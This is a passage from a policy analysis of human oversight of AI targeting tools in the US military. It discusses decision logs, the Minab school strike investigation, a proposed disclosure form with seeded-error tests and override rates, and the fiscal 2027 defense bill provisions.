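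These descriptions suggest what a good log should include. If an officer uploads a document to Threads, the log should include a copy, because the document may not be in any intelligence database. If a staff builds its own function in Logic for ranking targets, the log should record the function's version as well as the model's name and version, because someone could change the function without changing the model. An auditor should ask for both versions.

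The Defense Innovation Unit claims that Thunderforge users can trace how the AI reached a result, which is the closest any public statement about the system comes to describing a log. A planner could use this feature to check a draft, but an investigator could use it later only if the software saves the trace. The testing, evaluation and oversight promised in Agent Network's launch release might well include logs, but the release doesn't specify any of the fields in the table.

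### The August 2026 software instruction

The Pentagon has been more specific about the records people must keep when they write software with AI. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. The instruction requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that is critical to security or safety. Software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Designated authorities must also be able to audit and monitor the AI tools developers use.

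These rules govern how teams develop software, but an official could easily cite them as proof that people review what AI does in targeting. Suppose a programmer uses an AI coding tool to rewrite the part of a targeting program that holds each nomination until an officer acts. That function is surely critical to safety, so a person must review the new code. But once the program is running, the rules don't require the officer to read a nomination before accepting it, or the program to record which model wrote the nomination.

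The two kinds of record could be about different models. CSIS notes that neither the government nor its contractors have said publicly whether AI agents write Maven's code. If agents do write it, the instruction would require a record of the model that wrote the code, which might not be the model that summarizes intelligence for an officer.

One part of the instruction may apply more broadly, including to a tool that nominates targets. For each "AI-enabled capability", Pentagon organizations must set measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them while the capability is in operation. The instruction covers national security systems, but this requirement is in a section on software development, so the Pentagon might read it more narrowly. A legislator could reasonably ask to see Maven's benchmarks, although they would describe the tool's general performance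 and wouldn't explain a particular strike.

The instruction exempts software funded from the Pentagon's research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Thunderforge started as a prototype, so whether the instruction applies to it may depend on its source of funding and how far commands have begun to rely on it.

Other Pentagon guidance for developers comes closer to describing a decision log. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends recording prompts, model outputs and agent actions at every point of interaction. It also advises teams to keep and audit each version of a prompt as they would code. Those records would fill several rows of the bicycle shop's log. The guidance weakens the argument that such logging is impractical in principle, although it isn't about targeting.

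### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The number of deaths is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times article gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media for at least 168 *children* killed. Because 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, it is unclear unless the writer specifies which.

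Some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand urged the administration to release the investigation's findings within a week, according to Reuters' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026). In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which accuses him of ignoring laws on minimizing civilian casualties in connection with Minab. The summary in Reuters' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* doesn't mention AI.

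The Pentagon has published no finding on AI's part in the strike. In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an account from The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that the causes remained undisclosed. News searches up to 4 December found no published report.

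UN investigators have reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* identifies as launching indiscriminate attacks. The Los Angeles Times reports that the investigators also faulted the US for not doing everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Neither article reports a UN conclusion about any particular software.

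#### What officials say went wrong

The most detailed account comes from the unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They described smaller errors that added up. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main military intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalize targets. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from such a team reviewed the site. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

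The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company isn't responsible for data quality or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake.

Both claims can be true. Relying too much on software is a failure of its users and the people who train them, and it can happen even when the software works as designed. The officials had direct knowledge of the investigation, but they could share only part of it, and readers can't check their account against the report. Palantir also has an interest in the outcome.

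The wrong database entry might have caused the strike even without AI, since staff working by hand from it could have proposed the same building. But people involved in the review said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and someone who spent longer on the list might have looked at a recent picture. The site went into Maven with other potential targets and "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, a description that doesn't make clear whether software or a person recommended it.

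#### Which records would settle the question

Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To answer that, they need to know what information people had at the time.

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the database still list the site as military? | The entry's full history, with the date and source of each review |
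| Did AI recommend the school? | Maven's record of what ranked the site, including any language model and its version |
| Could Maven have found the 2019 remarks? | A list of the systems it could search, and its searches about the site |
| Did users have good reason to expect a warning about old data? | Contract terms, training material and a copy of the screen as users saw it |
| How closely did people check the site? | The images and files each reviewer opened, for how long, and what the reviewer wrote |

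The 2019 remarks show why a log from one platform may not be enough. In the invented example, the agents had the newspaper article and discarded it, so their log would show the mistake. At Minab, if Maven had no access to the analyst's remarks, its log could be complete without including them. An investigator would have to know that the other system existed and search it separately.

Even the date of a picture could matter. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school. But commercial images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017 and play markings in 2018, so a picture from 2019 should have shown them too. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building without anyone recognizing it as a school. A log identifying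 the picture and its date would show which.

A log should also list the checks that the software didn't run. If each nomination had included a note that Maven hadn't checked the age of the intelligence, the officers who expected a warning would have had a reason to check it themselves.

A person familiar with the work said that after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these features had already caught some anomalies. If the Pentagon has kept the February data, investigators could run the new features on the Minab entry. A warning would show that software could have caught the problem with the information available then. It wouldn't show that the February version malfunctioned, or that anyone would have acted on the warning in time.

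## Writing disclosures that outsiders can check

An investigator can use a decision log to reconstruct one strike, but very few people will ever see the log. Legislators, journalists and citizens need something shorter, such as a statement that a program publishes every six months and an inspector can compare with the logs. The eight items in the form below cover who may decide what, how closely people review AI output, how often they reject it, and what records they keep.

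### A disclosure form

| Item | Wording | Unit | Who could verify it | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to people | "The software may not [step] until a person accepts" | Steps, listed separately for deliberate and dynamic targeting | Operational testers, by trying each step | The software completes a listed step by itself |
| Approving role | "[Role] accepts or rejects each [output] before [next step]" | One role for each kind of output | The inspector general, from logs | Someone else accepts an output, or nobody does |
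| Minimum review | "Before accepting, the reviewer opens [evidence]" | Share of accepted outputs that met the minimum | The inspector general, from a random sample | The share in the sample is clearly lower |
| Seeded-error results | "Reviewers rejected [number] of [number] planted errors and [number] of [number] correct outputs" | Counts, with the date of the test | Testers from outside the command | The test records show other counts, or reviewers knew which cases were planted |
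| Override rate | "Reviewers rejected or materially changed [range] of the outputs they answered and left [range] unanswered" | Percentages over six months | GAO, by recounting from logs | The recount falls outside the range |
| Log retention | "The program keeps [fields] for [years]" | Years from the decision | The inspector general, by asking for old logs | A log from that period is missing or incomplete |
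| Exceptions | "[Role] suspended [item] [number] times" | Suspensions and hours | Congressional committees, from commanders' orders | The statement omits a suspension |
| Changes since the last statement | "Since [date], the program has changed [rules, models, definitions]" | Dated changes | Contracting officers, from version records | The statement omits a change |

Minimum review is the hardest item to word, because review times are easy to fake. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a stand-alone House bill from Rep. Beyer's office, suggests a better standard than a number of minutes. For five years, it would require anyone using an AI-enabled system in a use of force to verify the target with a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated" by AI. In the invented example, that rule might have revealed the bicycle shop.

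The rule also needs a date limit, because an officer could have satisfied it by consulting the outdated database entry for the Minab school. The bill's other wording is weaker. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for decisions to use such a system lethally, and the "or" lets the Pentagon choose the least demanding of the three.

Officers will adapt to any form that measures them. They might open another source for one second, for example. The form reports planted errors together with correct outputs, and people who don't answer to the command run the seeded tests. These steps make gaming harder but don't eliminate it, which is a good reason not to rank officers or commands by any single figure.

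The objection about paperwork in combat is weaker. Software can record who accepted a nomination, which files were open and when someone suspended a rule, so the reviewer would add only a short reason. If each reason took ten seconds, 1,000 nominations a day would add less than three hours of work in total, or about eight minutes for each of 20 reviewers. A seeded test would take longer. A thousand test cases at 12 minutes each would occupy the same 20 people for a ten-hour day, which seems feasible twice a year but not in the first week of a war. Opening a second source also takes time, but that time is part of the review and shouldn't count as paperwork.

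### The Agent Network assurance, rewritten

In June 2026 the Department of War wrote that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" that Agent Network supports. The table below replaces that sentence with eight lines. **Every rule, role and number in the left column is invented.** The real program's rules may be stricter, looser or quite different.

| Invented statement for January to June 2027 | What became testable |
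|---|---|
| 1. "Agents may search, flag, rank and draft without asking. They may not move a sensor, send a nomination to the commander or send an order to a unit until a person accepts." | Which decisions the promise covers. A tester can ask the agents to move a drone and see whether it moves before anyone accepts. |
| 2. "The chief of targeting or her deputy accepts or rejects each nomination. Only the commander approves strikes." | Who decides. One nomination that reached the commander without either officer's acceptance would make the line false. |
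| 3. "Before accepting, the officer opens a source that AI did not produce, dated within the past year. In a random sample of 400 accepted nominations, 97 percent met this rule." | What evidence the officer opened. An inspector can draw another sample and compare. |
| 4. "Testers from outside the command gave reviewers 300 planted errors and 700 correct nominations. They rejected 264 of the errors and 21 of the correct ones." | How many errors reviewers catch, and how many good nominations they lose. |
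| 5. "Reviewers rejected or materially changed 6 to 8 percent of the nominations they answered. They left 10 to 15 percent of all nominations unanswered." | How often people disagree with the software. GAO can recount from the logs. |
| 6. "The program keeps each decision log for five years, including the leads that agents discarded." | Whether evidence survives. An inspector can pick any day and ask for its logs. |
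| 7. "Commanders suspended line 3 four times, for 31 hours in total. Lines 1 and 2 stayed in force." | Whether the rules held under pressure. A fifth suspension would make the line false. |
| 8. "Since December 2026 the program has changed its language model twice. Testers repeated the test in line 4 after the second change only." | Whether the test results apply to the current model. |

A press release has room for lines 1 and 2 and a link to the others. Those two lines remove most of the ambiguity in the original wording because they don't use the words "select" and "in charge" and they state what the agents may do alone.

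A reader can combine lines 4 and 5 to estimate how many errors the reviewers accepted. The invented reviewers caught 88 percent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 3 percent of the correct nominations. If they did equally well on real nominations, and if material changes count as rejections, an override rate of 6 to 8 percent implies that roughly 3.5 to 6 percent of the software's nominations were wrong and that reviewers accepted about 4 to 7 errors for every 1,000 nominations they answered. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case more got through. Even so, a legislator could use the estimate to ask what happened to those errors between acceptance and a strike, while the phrase "every decision" gives no basis for that question.

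The new version is also less reassuring, because it reports that the reviewers missed 36 planted errors, a number a newspaper could put in a headline. If only one program published such a result, it would look worse than programs that published nothing, so Congress should require the same disclosure from every program that uses AI to nominate targets.

### Who should see what

Some of the details behind these lines would help an enemy, but most readers don't need them.

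| Level | Who has access | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reserved decisions, approving roles by job title, the kind of evidence a reviewer must open, total seeded-error results, override rates in ranges, retention periods, the number of suspensions and a dated list of changes |
| Classified | Congressional committees, GAO, the inspector general and operational testers | Figures for each command, task and workload, any minimum review times, which ranks may approve which strikes, the kinds of error that reviewers missed, and when and why commanders suspended a rule |
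| Incident | Investigators of a particular strike | The full decision log, with names, sources, screens, orders and legal advice |

An enemy who knew that one headquarters had three minutes for each nomination in busy hours could send decoys to overload it. Dates of suspensions could reveal when an operation was under way. The objection that disclosure helps adversaries is therefore valid for this second level of detail, but not for most of the first. For example, knowing that the chief of targeting accepts each nomination doesn't tell an enemy how to hide a launcher.

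The case for publishing seeded-error results is less clear-cut. An enemy who saw a published detection rate of 88 percent would learn that deception sometimes works, which any competent enemy already assumes. The useful information is which errors get through, such as workshops disguised as repair shops, and the form keeps that at the classified level.

The levels create a problem for the public, because a committee member who reads the classified figures can't repeat them. An inspector can reduce this problem by publicly marking each line of the statement "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unchecked". Readers would then know which lines someone had checked, and the marks would reveal no operational details.

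### Publishing figures about secret work

A program can hide individual operations by combining figures from several commands, covering six months in each statement and waiting a few more months to publish. Ranges conceal how busy the force was, but they must be narrow enough to show change. If the rate had doubled since the last statement, a range of "6 to 8 percent" would show it, but "0 to 50 percent" would not.

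Figures based on small numbers need extra care. If a command handled only three nominations in six months, a rejection rate of 33 percent would reveal that one was rejected. If the Pentagon withholds that command's figure but publishes the total and the figures for every other command, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction, so it has to withhold a second one too. Statistical agencies use this method to protect people and businesses. Results from exercises need less protection because they don't reveal the pace of real operations.

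US intelligence agencies already publish figures about sensitive work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has issued annual surveillance statistics since 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made much of this reporting mandatory. The statistics include the number of targets under Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. That number rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 290,000 in 2024. These totals show how much the program has grown but don't identify anyone.

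The same reports show why a form needs an item on changes. In 2022 the FBI gave its first count of its searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data, up to 3.4 million in a year. The count included many duplicates, and the bureau later changed how it counted. It had also tightened its search rules, so a lower number could have meant either fewer searches or different counting. The bureau recalculated the old figure with the new method and got about 3 million, compared with about 119,000 the following year. Readers could then tell that most of the drop came from fewer searches.

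These statistics have worked fairly well, partly because a court and Justice Department lawyers examine the records behind them. They are weakest where agencies find a figure hard to produce. For more than a decade, the agencies resisted senators' requests for an estimate of how many Americans' communications they collect while targeting foreigners.

The government published figures on drone strikes for a shorter period. In July 2016 the Obama administration reported 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015, with 64 to 116 noncombatant deaths. Giving a range was sensible because officials couldn't always identify the dead. But outside groups' estimates ran from about 200 to about 900, and readers couldn't compare the government's count with theirs strike by strike. An executive order required annual updates, but President Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019.

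The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties has a firmer basis because Congress requires it by law, though the report for 2021 appeared in September 2022, months after the legal deadline. The public reports have listed incidents by date and place, which lets groups such as Airwars, a British monitoring organization, compare them with their own records. For 2020 the Pentagon counted 23 civilians killed, while Airwars' most conservative estimate was about 100. Much of the gap comes from the military's decisions about which allegations are credible. A disclosure form would have the same weakness if the command that accepted a nomination also decided whether it was an error.

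### Who can ask now

The armed services committees can get classified answers most directly. They can call officials to a hearing, request documents, and make funding conditional on the reply. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's defense bill contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The penalty is small, but it falls on the people who can produce the answer. The committees are limited mainly by attention, because a member has to want the detail and keep asking for it.

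GAO is well placed to recalculate an override rate because it has statisticians and a legal right to most agency records. It usually starts work when a law requires it or a congressional committee requests it. It can't force the Pentagon to accept its recommendations, but it publishes which ones remain open.

The Pentagon's inspector general is better suited to checking logs, because the office can inspect the military's records and subpoena a contractor's. The defense secretary can block an audit that touches operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it, but he then has to explain the decision to Congress, so an unexplained gap in an audit would be worth asking about.

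Testing with seeded errors would fit the work of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office examines whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The Senate bill would give the office more AI work. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress rejects that cut, the office could have too few testers and produce thin reports on AI targeting tools, even if the law requires the testing.

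Contracting officers have the most influence before the contract is signed. They can require the supplier to provide log exports, version records and access for outside testers, and refuse a product that lacks them. Adding these terms later usually means negotiating a change and paying for it. Contracting officers can verify that the software has a "reject" button, but not that the officers operating the software use the button well.

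Anyone can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, though replies can take years. The act covers existing records, and agencies don't have to answer questions or do calculations, so a request for "Maven's override rate" may produce nothing if nobody has worked it out. It is better to request a test report, the training slides on rejecting a nomination, or the user manual's pages on logs. The Pentagon can withhold classified passages and trade secrets, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them.

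A reader may be able to check record retention without filing a request. Agencies can't lawfully destroy federal records without a schedule approved by the National Archives, which posts many of these schedules online.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Congress has been considering several of these requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. The House and Senate versions take different approaches.

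#### The House text

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would extend Pentagon policy to software that makes recommendations. Section 1513 would give the defense secretary a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including tools for operational planning and target development. Thunderforge, Maven Smart System and Agent Network all seem to fit that description. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the proposal a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

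The new policy would have to set requirements for operator intervention, override mechanisms, auditability and traceability. Through 2032, the secretary would also report to the defense committees at least every six months on the systems that officials had reviewed and whether they had approved, restricted or suspended each one. That schedule suits the disclosure form. But the section doesn't require override rates, seeded-error results, the number of exceptions or a public version of the report. A member could offer a short amendment that adds the eight items to the report and requires an unclassified summary.

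Section 1501 would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including harm that an AI system causes, operation outside approved limits, and near misses. It would protect troops and contractors from retaliation if they report problems in good faith, and it would require the Pentagon to have a way for analysts to get the relevant logs quickly. Annual reports from 2027 to 2031 would give the number of incidents "in unclassified form", with an optional classified annex. These reports wouldn't automatically be published, so a committee might still have to release them.

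The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. It covers an event in which an AI system "causes" unintended harm. After the strike on the bicycle shop, an official could argue that the commander caused the harm when she approved the option. The near-miss category might cover this case, but the simplest fix is to explicitly include any wrong AI output that a person accepted and acted on.

In the same House document, the committee asks the Pentagon to send Congress an evaluation of Thunderforge by 1 March 2027, with input from every participating command. The evaluation would cover whether the program improves the quality and speed of planning, finds less obvious strategies and can move out of the prototype stage. The committee doesn't ask how planners review the drafts. The request is in the report that accompanies the bill. Such reports aren't law, but the Pentagon usually responds to requests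 in them. The committee could also ask for the evaluation to include how many drafts planners materially changed and how many planted errors they caught.

#### The Senate text

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill comes closer to regulating the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The bill would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists section 1653 as "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". Section 1650's title refers to "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, which suggests rules for tracing an output to its sources.

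The record-keeping requirement is the most useful of these because an inspector can ask for the records and see whether they exist. Other phrases in the bill share the weakness of the directive they build on. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as requiring "ultimate human responsibility" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a commander can have ultimate responsibility for a nomination she never saw.

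The committee drew on several earlier bills, and readers can check any final text for their qualifications. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, on GovInfo, calls for supervision and a means of intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A supplier could meet that wording by designing a system that nobody can supervise and then arguing that supervision doesn't suit the design. The bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's text largely follows, would require oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). When that requirement ends would depend on who sets the threshold and whether they measure the software alone or together with its reviewers.

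UPI (2026) describes a June Senate bill that would require disclosure of the designated commanders who order force involving autonomous weapons. This requirement resembles the form's second item. A job title is enough for the public, and publishing an officer's name could put her in danger.

#### How much to fix in law

Commanders need to adapt, and officials expect the rules to change too. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he believed policy would change more often than before. He cited changing threats and lessons from Iran. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favors legislative oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening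 restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

This objection applies to a statute that fixes, say, five minutes of review for every nomination, since no single minimum suits every target and Congress might take years to amend the rule. It doesn't apply to a duty to disclose, because under the form a commander can suspend a rule during an attack and the program can rewrite its rules the next morning, as long as the program reports both. Frequent changes make regular statements more necessary, because a promise made in June may describe a model and a policy that are no longer in use by December.

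#### Status and the change of control

Neither version was law as of 17 November 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives it as 216 to 212. MeriTalk reports that the passed bill includes the AI incident program. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), and the full chamber hadn't taken up the bill since.

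Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November. That month, Senator Tim Kaine said the policy bill and the defense spending bill would "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That links the AI provisions to a larger dispute about money, and temporary funding is due to run out on 11 December. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new committees start again.

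Democrats won both chambers in November and will control those committees from that date. Greenberg Traurig expects Adam Smith to chair the House committee and Jack Reed the Senate one. Reed co-wrote the bill that much of the Senate's AI text comes from, so those provisions have a good chance of returning if they expire. Smith has promised to seek more public testimony from senior officials and revive a subcommittee for oversight and investigations. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats also plan to scrutinize Pentagon contracting.

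Either of the new chairs could send the Pentagon the eight-item form in January without waiting for a bill, ask for the first answers on Agent Network and Maven, and have GAO check them. The Pentagon could answer slowly or refuse, since a letter lacks the force of a statute. But the committees write the next defense bill in the spring, and they could cut part of a program's budget if an answer is missing.
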